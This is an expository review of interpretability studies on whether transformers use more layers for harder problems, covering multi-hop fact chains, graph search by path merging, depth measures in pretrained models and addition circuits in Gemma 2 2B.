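They also trained shallower models on the smaller dataset. To exceed 90 per cent accuracy, a model needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. A two-layer model got 31 per cent of the two-hop questions right.

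This looks like growth, with the same kind of lookup repeated in more layers, although Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of hops, so these results do not show one model using more of its layers on a harder question. Their curriculum experiment comes closer, because they trained one model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. The model developed a circuit for the first intermediate entity in the first stage, for the second in the next stage, and for the third in the last, with each circuit building on the earlier ones. Without a curriculum, all three circuits appeared together at around step 17,000.

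The curriculum also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed on the larger dataset from 2 million to 100,000, though it required 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions as well. Mixing the same easier questions in from the start left the requirement at 2 million four-hop questions, so the order was essential. Even with the curriculum, four hops took more data than three.

### A lower bound on the number of layers

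Yao and colleagues proved that the number of layers $L$ must satisfy

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

for some sets of relations, where $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $d$ the number of hidden units and $H$ the number of heads. The number of hops $k$ can be at most the number of entities minus two.

The proof counts how much information can reach the end of the prompt. The relations come before the person's name and attention only reaches backwards, so the name cannot affect how the model processes the relations. The name and the tokens after it, four in all, can get information about the relations only through attention. Each head in each layer can send each of these tokens at most $pd$ bits, which makes $4LpdH$ bits in total. Those bits have to identify where the chain of relations leads from every possible starting person. Yao and colleagues construct a pair of relations whose chains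 of length $k$ can produce at least $(3/2)^k$ different mappings. Telling these apart takes more than $k/2$ bits, so $4LpdH$ must be at least $k/2$.

For this argument, Yao and colleagues assume that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. If it did, a head could collect different information for different people, and the count would no longer hold. They consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way that attention that varies by person would help, but they leave open whether the bound holds without it.

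The bound is also very loose. With 16-bit numbers and the dimensions of GPT-2 small (768 hidden units and 12 heads), $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, so the bound does not rule out one layer handling over a million hops. It shows that the required depth eventually grows in proportion to $k$ if the model's width stays fixed, but it does not explain why four hops took five layers in the experiment.

### Searching from every point at once

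Depth can grow much more slowly if the model works on several parts of the chain in parallel. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs whose points are connected by arrows. The prompt lists the arrows, a start and a goal, and the model must name the next point on a path to the goal. Difficulty depends on the lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from a wrong one.

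The model uses a method called path merging. At each point's token, it stores the set of points it has found so far to be reachable from that point. In each layer, attention copies in the set stored at a point on the edge of this set, and the model merges the two. The model does this for every point at the same time, so the distance each set covers can double with each layer.

Suppose a path runs eight steps from A to I, and both methods use layer 1 to read the arrows. In each later layer, a serial method follows one arrow, while path merging doubles the distance covered from every point.

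| After layer | Serial: steps followed | Parallel: reach from each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | – |

In layer 4, for example, the token for A already has everything up to E, and the token for E has everything up to I, so joining them connects A to I. For these eight steps, the serial method needs nine layers and the parallel method needs four. For 16 steps, they need 17 and five.

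The exact rate at which a transformer's reach grows with depth depends on its design. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer with $L \ge 3$ layers can look ahead $1 + 2^{L-3}$ steps while writing out a search, so eight steps take six layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that receives the graph's connections as a matrix. Its reach triples with each layer, so two layers cover nine steps.

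Parallel search needs somewhere to store the intermediate results. In the graph task, the whole graph is in the prompt, and each point has its own tokens. In Yao and colleagues' task, the facts are in the weights, and the bridge entities don't appear in the question. To merge two hops before reading the person's name, a model would have to store the result of that pair of relations for every person.

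Saparov and colleagues looked for path merging in a six-layer model they had trained on lookaheads from 1 to 20. They found it in at least 92 per cent of test graphs at every lookahead, compared with at most 5 per cent for an untrained model. A serial method could have covered only about five steps. But many merges did not join the largest sets available, so the reach did not always double. The model expands the sets from every point regardless of the question, so a longer path can use the same layers, which is closer to reuse than the layer-by-layer lookup is.

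*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of a single trained model relying on more of its circuit for harder instances. The six-layer model finds paths in trees of 16 nodes, with 99.7 per cent accuracy on new trees. It starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer, for up to five steps. It also climbs from other nodes, stores those partial paths at tokens it does not otherwise need, and can join them to the main path. Patching these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four steps, hardly any on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones. The model may build the partial paths on every tree, but its answer depends on them only when the path is long.

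Brinkmann and colleagues also found a fallback heuristic in the last two layers. It favours next points that are not dead ends, which is often a good guess on long paths because they have fewer branches in these trees. On paths of more than five steps, the heads in these layers no longer appeared to be only climbing the tree. So in harder cases the circuit grows, and some of its components also change what they do.

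### Larger graphs are harder to learn

A method that fits into a model's layers may still be difficult to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on graphs of up to 50 points, with 14 random starts for each maximum graph size. Eight layers of perfect doubling would reach 128 steps, which is enough for any of these graphs. Yet as the maximum size grew, the share of models that learned the task within 236 million examples fell to almost nothing.

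Adding parameters did not solve the problem either. Among models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, tested on graphs of up to 31 points, the larger ones made faster progress at first, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the solution. Letting the models write out a search step by step reduced the number of layers required, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

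Training on easier examples seems to matter here too. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained small eight-layer transformers on paths of a single length. The models learned to plan three steps ahead but failed at four, and making them larger did not help. Saparov and colleagues trained their models on both short and long lookaheads, which Xu and colleagues regard as a built-in curriculum.

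Training on graphs that are too hard can strengthen a cruder method. Ye and colleagues trained models to predict whether pairs of points in a graph were connected, and split the learned weights into two parts. One part follows connections through the graph, and the other predicts that two points are connected if both have many neighbours. Training on connected points that are too far apart for the model's layers to link strengthens the second part. A two-layer model trained on unrestricted random graphs was almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains, although the paths in those chains were short enough for two layers. When Ye and colleagues excluded graphs with longer paths from the training data, the model could handle the chains.

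### Past the longest chain in training

When Saparov and colleagues trained a model only on lookaheads up to 12, its accuracy was 99 per cent at 13 and 96 per cent at 14, but 67 per cent at 16 and about 50 per cent from 17 onwards. They still found path merging in 84 per cent of the graphs at lookahead 20, so the model apparently kept using the same method after its answers became unreliable. Saparov and colleagues attribute the errors to incomplete merges, which had been good enough for the distances in training.

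Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in large language models that they fine-tuned to name the first point on the branch leading to a goal. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. When the models failed on problems just beyond their training depth, they mostly named a later point on the correct branch, having traced the path only part of the way back from the goal.

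Ordinary transformers did worse on chains of facts stored in the weights. Kohli and colleagues trained models with up to 24 layers. The deeper ones learned longer chains, but none could go beyond the number of hops in its training data. Models that run the same four layers repeatedly did better, since every repetition can use the same stored facts. After training on up to 12 hops with eight repetitions, one such model reached 19 hops when it could repeat the layers more than eight times. Too many repetitions made its answers worse.

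Looped models share weights across steps, but they can still do worse on unfamiliar two-hop combinations than on familiar ones. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that the vector a looped model produces for the bridge entity is not in the form the next lookup needs. Replacing that vector with the entity's ordinary input vector nearly closed the gap.

An earlier experiment by Kohli and colleagues seemed to show much better extrapolation, from 40 hops in training to 80 in testing. They patched a 60-hop example and found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In that dataset, a relation could lead from several people to the same person, so different starting points tended to merge over a long chain, and the final relations almost determined the answer. The model had replaced the full lookup with a shortcut that worked better on longer chains. They then rebuilt the dataset so that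 no relation led from two entities to the same one, which made the shortcut useless. The 19-hop result comes from this corrected version.

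## More hops in pretrained language models

Small models trained on chains of invented facts look up one entity after another in successive layers. Pretrained language models, which learn their facts from ordinary text, can sometimes name the mother of the singer of "Superstition" without first writing the singer's name. There is good evidence that they often do this with two lookups in sequence, but researchers disagree about what happens when the chain gets longer. The circuit grows if the model continues the chain in later layers. If the model uses the same layers for any number of hops, then either those layers can handle several hops together or the model reaches the answer some other way.

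### Two lookups in sequence

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity, which is Stevie Wonder in the "Superstition" question. About 70 per cent of the time, the entity's name was more probable there than in a prompt with a different description. For the second hop, they altered the activations to strengthen the name. This moved the output closer, about 60 per cent of the time, to the output for a prompt that gives the name directly, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

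Both tests succeeded on about 40 per cent of prompts, against 25 per cent by chance. Results varied widely across the 52 types of question, and for up to 23 per cent of the types the two hops worked together on more than 80 per cent of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) then looked for the layers where each lookup happens. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and removed any that a model could answer from a fragment, for example by answering "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". To read a vector from the residual stream, they used Patchscopes, which copies the vector into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector represents.

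The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first recovered each entity, counting only questions the model answered correctly. The bridge entity appears at the end of its description ("the performer of Imagine"), and the answer appears at the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Layers in the model | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
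| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The order is the same in all six models tested. But Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity in only 46 to 75 per cent of these questions, so the averages leave out many cases in which the model may have done something else.

When Llama 3 8B could recall each fact separately but got the combined question wrong, the bridge entity appeared about three layers later than in its correct answers. Biran and colleagues suggest that when the first lookup happens late, the second has to happen in layers that do not hold the necessary fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same token and reran the model from there. This back-patching lets the model use its early layers again, and it corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They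 counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so a fixed pair would correct fewer.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in small models. For some facts, the upper layers had learned only to pass on an answer the lower layers had already found.

Biran and colleagues expected questions with three or more hops to work in a similar way, but they tested only two.

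### Skipping layers and erasing tokens

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that models use more layers for longer chains. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and checked their results on other Llama and Qwen models.

Their first method is layer skipping. They run a prompt normally, then run it again with one layer $s$ left out, so that the residual stream passes that layer unchanged. If $h_l$ is the stream after layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar h_l$ is the stream in the second run, the effect on a later layer $l$ is

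$$\frac{\lVert (h_l - h_{l-1}) - (\bar h_l - \bar h_{l-1})\rVert}{\lVert h_l - h_{l-1}\rVert}.$$

This is the change in what layer $l$ adds, relative to what it normally adds. A large value means layer $l$ was building on the output of layer $s$. Another version of the test skips layer $s$ only up to a certain token and measures the effect on later tokens.

On school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had almost no such effect, apart from a few layers at the top, but it still affected the prediction of the next word. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers mostly adjust the probabilities of the next word and don't produce intermediate results for later use.

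The second method, residual erasure, shows until which layer the model needs the information at a particular token. The researchers replace the token's vector after a given layer with an average vector from many texts, then measure how much the probabilities of the answer change. If the model calculates step by step, the numbers for the last step should matter until a later layer than the numbers for the first. In an arithmetic example on Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers were about equally important until the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but they too showed no sign of further lookups in the second half of the network.

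To compare many questions, Csordás and colleagues reduced the skipping results to a single number, the depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, measured by how much later layers change at later tokens when layer $l$ is skipped. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. For example, if the four layers of a small model have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0. If the importances become 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a harder question, the score rises to 3.0.

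They calculated the score on MQuAKE, which contains factual questions with up to four hops, and on MATH, which contains mathematics problems graded by difficulty. The score did not rise with the number of hops or the difficulty level. They used only 20 questions for each number of hops and each level, which is enough to reveal a large shift but could miss a small one. The result was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models, although the Qwen models used more of their layers on every question.

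### Training from scratch gives a different result

The same paper contains evidence that transformers can learn to use more layers for longer calculations. Csordás and colleagues trained models with about 244 million parameters on arithmetic alone. Using residual erasure, they found that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger in a model that shares weights between layers, and stronger again when the models were trained to predict only the answer and not the question. This evidence comes from a close look at four examples, so it is less systematic than the depth score results.

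They then trained a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same kind of arithmetic. In individual examples, the training mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer, although it had at first seemed to increase the depth the model used considerably. The model still stopped needing the different numbers at about the same layer. Pretraining on general text may therefore fix a way of using the layers that later training does not easily change.

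### Three measures of effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They define effective depth as the layer at which a model stops composing new information and starts refining a prediction. One of their measures compares the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream. The similarity is negative when the layer removes something from the stream and positive when it strengthens what is already there. This measure places the effective depth at the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive. The other two measures use the logit lens to find the layer at which the prediction starts to resemble the final one.

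Hu and colleagues compared three datasets: HellaSwag, which tests everyday language understanding, GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and AIME24, which has problems from a mathematics contest. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the first measure put the effective depth slightly later for mathematics, at layer 46 on both mathematics sets compared with layer 43 on HellaSwag. One of the logit-lens measures put it slightly earlier for mathematics, at layer 57 on GSM8K and 59 on AIME24 compared with 60 on HellaSwag. They conclude that depth does not adapt to difficulty.

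They acknowledge that their measures are unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, a logit-lens measure put the effective depth at layers 20, 1 and 24 on the three datasets. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so even a steady trend would have been hard to attribute to difficulty.

Hu and colleagues also tested models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. These models had about the same effective depth as the models they came from. Their extra ability probably comes from writing more steps.

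*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) supports the general picture in a different way. It concludes that most layers, on most data, do not combine simple parts into more complex ones. A minority of layers could still do so on a minority of inputs, which might include long chains.

### Family stories with two to ten hops

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that loose definitions of difficulty had hidden an effect. They used short stories in which each sentence gives one family relation. A two-hop story might say that Michael has a son named John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model should continue with "daughter". They generated 100 test stories for each length from two to ten hops, with no irrelevant sentences. They allowed only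 single-token answers, so the model has to finish working out the answer in the pass that produces that token.

The pretrained models tested came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the logit lens began to assign high probability to family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, this happened at the same layer for short and long stories, and accuracy was poor. But in Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, accuracy and the probability of family words began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones.

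This is the strongest evidence for growth in pretrained models, but part of it concerns plausible answers rather than correct ones. A model can raise the probability of all family words before it distinguishes the correct one. The final output can also fail to reflect what the middle layers contain. In Phi-4-Reasoning, logit lens accuracy on ten-hop stories reached 50 per cent in the middle layers but fell to 10 per cent at the last layer, where the model often predicted a blank line to be filled in.

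Curth and colleagues then used patching to follow information from one relation to the answer. They took stories about brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the right answer changed too. They patched single vectors from the original story into the changed one and measured how far the original answer returned. If patching the changed word restores the answer, the model still needs to read that word, whereas if patching the last token restores it, the information has already arrived there.

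In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer and, on average, also reached the last token earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a simple picture in which each added hop delays the answer by another layer. Curth and colleagues suggest that the earlier arrival leaves more layers for refining the answer. When they repeated the test on stories with a wider mixture of relations, information again left the changed word earlier but did not reach the last token earlier. Longer stories also contain more words, and the experiment had no short chains padded to the same length, so the number of hops may not be the only cause.

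### Light and full fine-tuning

The results were clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. They used both full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights and trains small additions to them, in this case only in the attention heads.

Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on. In the fully fine-tuned models, the correct answer emerged at later layers as the number of hops increased, especially in larger models. In the LoRA models, it emerged at about the same depth for all lengths. Patching nevertheless showed that both kinds used more layers to combine information from longer stories, starting earlier and finishing later. The fully fine-tuned models used many more layers for this. They also passed more information about earlier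 relations through later relation words in the story, as if computing partial relations before they reached the question.

Full fine-tuning destroyed the models' general command of language. Perplexity, a common measure of this, is lower when a model predicts text better. On ordinary encyclopaedia text, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 15.6 before training, 15.7 after LoRA and more than 1,000 after full fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model needs its early layers to recognise words and phrases, which leaves fewer layers for long chains. The fully fine-tuned models did not need them for this and could start combining relations in the first layers.

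The LoRA models also did better on stories longer than any in their training. They kept their accuracy on 11 to 15 hops, while the fully fine-tuned models got worse. One explanation Curth and colleagues offer is that full fine-tuning taught a model to use all its layers on the lengths it had seen, leaving none for longer stories.

But a 15-hop story may not require 15 steps. The generator builds families with only three generations, so longer stories must contain more brothers and sisters, and adding a sibling to a chain usually doesn't change the answer. In one of the five-hop examples, the first three sentences establish that Jim is Kenneth's grandson. The next two add a brother of Jim and a brother of that brother, who are also Kenneth's grandsons. A model could also get many answers right by counting how many generations the relations go up and down. It could count across all the sentences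 at once, without following the chain in order, so it would need no additional layers for a longer story. Curth and colleagues acknowledge that the longer stories may contain shortcuts, so the success of the LoRA models does not show that they can follow longer chains.

### Answers that appear before the intermediate fact

Questions about real-world facts allow a different kind of shortcut. A model may associate the words of a question directly with the answer, because they often occur together in its training text, and never use the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues removed the most obvious cases from their two-hop questions, but a four-hop question contains more words that the model might associate with the answer.

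In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops. They studied questions that a model answered correctly and whose individual facts it could also recall. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared in Llama 3 8B. As before, they looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the subject (the entity named in the question) and for the answer at the last token of the question.

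| Hops | First bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the order matches what Biran and colleagues found. On four-hop questions, the final answer appears before the first bridge entity, so the model cannot have found it by completing the chain in sequence. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts related to the words in the question, including some from the end of the chain, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer. If so, the step-by-step route would be the most likely of several, and the easiest to see with two hops.

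To test whether the model uses these early traces, Liu and colleagues disrupted individual activations by replacing them with those from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, disrupting early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than disrupting the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, disrupting the last tokens had a much weaker effect than disrupting the subject.

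The two pieces of evidence come mainly from different models. The reversed order is clear in Llama 3 8B, where the early traces at the last token have little influence. These traces have more influence in GPT-J, but its four-hop averages keep the expected order, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. If the direct association does gain influence as hops are added, this is reweighting towards a fallback heuristic, and GPT-J is the better example of it.

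Accuracy only partly fits a simple account in which each hop needs further layers. When Llama 3 8B knew each individual fact a question relied on, it correctly answered 59 per cent of two-hop questions and 41 per cent of both three-hop and four-hop questions, although the account predicts that four hops should be harder than three. In GPT-J the share fell with each added hop, from 44 to 27 to 19 per cent. Questions with different numbers of hops also concern different facts, which could explain some of these results.

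Shortcuts do not explain every success. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which could not have appeared beside the answers in earlier training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. When they succeeded, they must have connected the two facts themselves.

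Recent models can answer some questions that need longer chains of reasoning, even when they must answer at once. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports tests with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro, which had to answer immediately, was right on 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop ones, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering such questions without writing out any steps. These results don't show which layers perform the reasoning, and outside researchers cannot patch these models because their weights are not public.

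### Why the studies disagree

The main studies of depth differ in several ways at once.

| | Csordás and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a question harder | More hops, or a higher difficulty level | A different dataset | More relations in a story |
| Tokens measured | Several in each answer | All answer tokens | Mainly the one before the answer |
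| Main measure | Effect of skipping layers on later tokens | Direction of layer outputs, logit lens | Logit lens, patching |
| Largest model | 405 billion parameters (70 billion for the depth score) | 32 billion | 14 billion |

Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement. In the family stories, only some of the larger models showed the effect, yet the depth score stayed flat in a model five times larger than any of these. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. Its depth score did not change with the number of hops in MQuAKE, but in the family stories its predictions emerged later with more hops. The difference must come from the task, the measure or both.

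Curth and colleagues attribute much of it to averaging over many tokens, which could dilute a change at the one token where the model computes the answer. Their data only partly support this. When they applied measures like those of the earlier studies to the family stories, they found small, inconsistent differences in the pretrained models. Middle and later layers sometimes added slightly more on longer stories, but this appeared in the average over all tokens, not at the final token alone. The choice of measure therefore seems to matter more than the averaging.

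The depth score could miss growth in two ways. First, it counts only a layer's influence on later tokens. In the two-hop questions of Biran and colleagues, the second lookup happens at the last token of the question, and the model can use the result directly to produce the next word. A layer that does only this may hardly affect any later token, so the score would give it little weight.

The other is that the score is an average position. Suppose a model has four layers with importances of 1, 4, 4 and 1. Its score is 2.5. If a longer chain spreads the same work evenly over all four layers, the score is still 2.5. On the family stories, the fine-tuned models changed in roughly this way, starting the work in earlier layers and finishing it in later ones.

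The tasks also differ in where the facts are. MQuAKE requires a model to retrieve each fact from its weights, so the model can look up a fact in later layers only if those layers store it. In a family story, every relation is in the prompt, where attention can reach it from any layer. A model might use more depth for stories but be unable to do so for stored facts.

A useful first step would be to test the measures on a model whose method is already known. The small model that Yao and colleagues trained on two, then three, then four hops finds each successive entity in a later layer. If the depth score stays flat in that model as hops increase, it cannot detect layer-by-layer lookup, and the flat results in pretrained models are little evidence of whether they use it.

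The deciding experiment would use one pretrained model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, with both family stories and questions about stored facts. Every question would have a one-token answer that the model gets right, and padding would make the text of short chains as long as that of long ones. Researchers would remove any question that the model can still answer after they delete the subject or one of the relations. For the remaining questions, they would replace each bridge entity's vector, one layer at a time, with one from a chain that leads to a different answer, and record the last layer at which the replacement changes the model's answer.

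If the circuit grows with each hop, replacing each successive entity should stop affecting the answer at a later layer, and a fourth hop should continue this pattern. If the model handles all the hops in a fixed set of layers, these effects should end at about the same depth regardless of the number of hops. If it relies on a shortcut, replacing a bridge entity should have little effect at any layer.

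## Longer numbers in addition

Unlike a chain of facts, a sum can grow in two ways, because either number can gain digits. Two studies of Gemma 2 2B compared the model's circuits for all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. Both found that the circuit depended both on how long the numbers are and on how their lengths compare. Below, a "7+2 problem" means a seven-digit number plus a two-digit number.

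### Attention heads in three groups

In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) start from the expectation that a model that has learned to add should treat eight-digit numbers the same way as four-digit ones. They call a model algorithmically stable if no two of its circuits for a set of tasks are further apart than some distance $\varepsilon$. If the circuits for two tasks are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, they call the difference an algorithmic phase transition. The change need not be sudden, despite the name, and the researcher chooses $\varepsilon$.

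They first measured accuracy on 1,000 problems of each type, giving the model two solved examples of the same type each time. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, though more slowly when one of them had a single digit. The model also did better when the longer number came first. Based on this pattern, they proposed three groups: symmetric problems, where the numbers are equally long; boundary problems, where one number has a single digit; and interior problems, which are the rest.

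To find the circuits, they ran the model on one problem, replaced the output of a single attention head with its output on another problem of the same type, and measured how much the probability of the other problem's answer rose. When they plotted the problem types by the influence of each head, the three groups mostly separated.

In symmetric problems, the most influential heads were mainly in layers 14 to 17 of the model's 26, with some around layers 5 and 8. In boundary problems, the heads' influence peaked in the early layers and again in the later ones, and many more heads took part when the second number was longer. In interior problems, the influential heads were spread throughout the model and included many that mattered in the other two types of problem. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model solves interior problems by using the other two circuits together.

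The method cannot establish that the circuits grow, although this looks like growth. The circuit diagrams show the top 10 per cent of heads for every type, so each circuit has the same number of heads. The maps used to compare groups show how often each head is in the top 5 per cent across a group's types. A group's map will look diffuse if its types rely on different heads, even if each type relies on only a few.

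The study also left out the MLP layers, on the grounds that they mainly retrieve facts. This is a large omission for arithmetic. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to rank components on six tasks, including addition, and MLP layers made up more than 90 per cent of the circuits in both versions of Gemma 2 2B they tested.

### Ranking every edge

Sun repeated the comparison in 2025 with the MLP layers included, using a graph of about 79,000 edges. Instead of choosing which edges belong to the circuit, he gave each edge $e$ a score:

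$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big].$$

Here $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that edge disrupted, $x$ is a problem and $y$ its answer. For addition, $L$ measures how far the disruption shifts the model's probabilities for each token of the answer, given the correct earlier tokens, and adds up these shifts. The full set of scores is called the soft circuit. Sun estimated the soft circuit for each of the 64 types with EAP-IG.

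To compare two soft circuits, he ranked the edges in each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Two soft circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if $\rho$ is at least $\alpha$. Suppose a model's five edges rank as follows on three types of problem.

| Edge | Rank in type A | Rank in type B | Rank in type C |
|---|---|---|---|
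| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For $n$ edges whose ranks differ by $d_i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which for five edges is 1 minus a twentieth of the sum of squared differences. Between A and B the squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ is 0.7. It is also 0.7 between B and C, but only 0.2 between A and C. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, A is equivalent to B, and B to C, but A is not equivalent to C. Sun draws a link between every equivalent pair and counts each connected group as a family, so all three types belong to one family.

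Circuit stability is the average similarity over pairs of types:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon.$$

The types $s$ and $s'$ are drawn independently, in proportion to how common they are in the task. If A, B and C are equally common, a third of the draws pair a type with itself, and the average is 0.69. If a task can be divided into types in several ways, the definition uses the division with the lowest average.

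Spearman's correlation weights a ten-place change equally at the top and bottom of the ranking. Most of the 79,000 edges probably have little effect on the answer, so two soft circuits can have a modest correlation even if they agree on the edges that matter. Comparing only the highest-scoring edges avoids this problem. Sun compared the top 200 edges for three types to check whether the model reuses components within a family. The 7+7 and 8+8 circuits had many components in common, while the 2+7 circuit was largely distinct from both.

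### Families that follow the difference in length

Sun describes roughly five families at $\alpha = 0.6$. The table lists each family's members as he plots them, with the range of the model's accuracy.

| Family | Number of types | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths, from 2+2 to 8+8 | 7 | 22–94 |
| Lengths that differ by one, and 1+1 | 15 | 6–95 |
| First number longer by at least two digits, except 4+2 | 20 | 3–93 |
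| First number has one digit, second has three or more | 6 | 71–84 |
| First number has at least two digits, second is longer by at least three | 10 | 7–58 |

The other six types are not linked to any family. They are 4+2 and the five types from 2+4 to 6+8 in which the second number is two digits longer than the first.

The families follow the difference in length between the two numbers much more closely than the total number of digits. A 2+2 problem has four digits and an 8+8 problem has 16, but they are in the same family. A 2+3 problem has only one more digit than a 2+2 problem but is in a different family. The order matters too, since 7+2 and 2+7 are in different families.

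This also rules out prompt length as the main explanation. Gemma 2 uses one token per digit, and Sun put three solved examples before each problem, so a 1+1 prompt contains about a dozen digits and an 8+8 prompt about 90. If prompt length determined the family, 2+2 and 8+8 should be far apart, and 7+2 and 2+7, whose prompts are equally long, should be together.

The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is one family. Between 0.5 and 0.53, the types with a much longer second number split from those with a much longer first number. Most of the remaining splits happen between 0.58 and 0.79, and at 1 every type is its own family. The threshold of 0.6, which gives five families, falls where the count changes quickly, so there is nothing special about five. The order of the splits is better evidence than the count because it does not depend on a single threshold. Sun also plotted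 the soft circuits with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together and needs no such threshold. The same groups appeared, although t-SNE can make gradual variation look like separate clusters.

Sun takes the single family at 0.4 as a sign that all the types share some components important for arithmetic. Families form through chains of links, so two types in that family could still have a correlation well below 0.4. The shared components also may not be specific to arithmetic. Li and Subramani found that the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks shared, on average, 56 per cent of their combined components. Addition's circuit did have a distinctive part, because disabling the components it did not share with another task's circuit removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

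### Swapping the two numbers

Sun argues that a model that understands addition should be equally accurate on $a + b$ and $b + a$, and use the same circuit for both, since the two sums are equal. Gemma 2 2B got 70 per cent of 6+2 problems right but only 47 per cent of 2+6 problems. The gap was also above 20 points between 5+2 and 2+5, and between 6+3 and 3+6. The model did better with the longer number first in 23 of the 28 pairs of problem types that differ only in order.

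The families partly match these gaps. When the lengths differ by one, both orders belong to the same family, and putting the longer number first raised accuracy by about 4 points on average. For the other pairs, whose two orders are never in the same family, the average gain was about 10 points. But those pairs also differ more in length, which could make the order matter more even if the circuit stayed the same.

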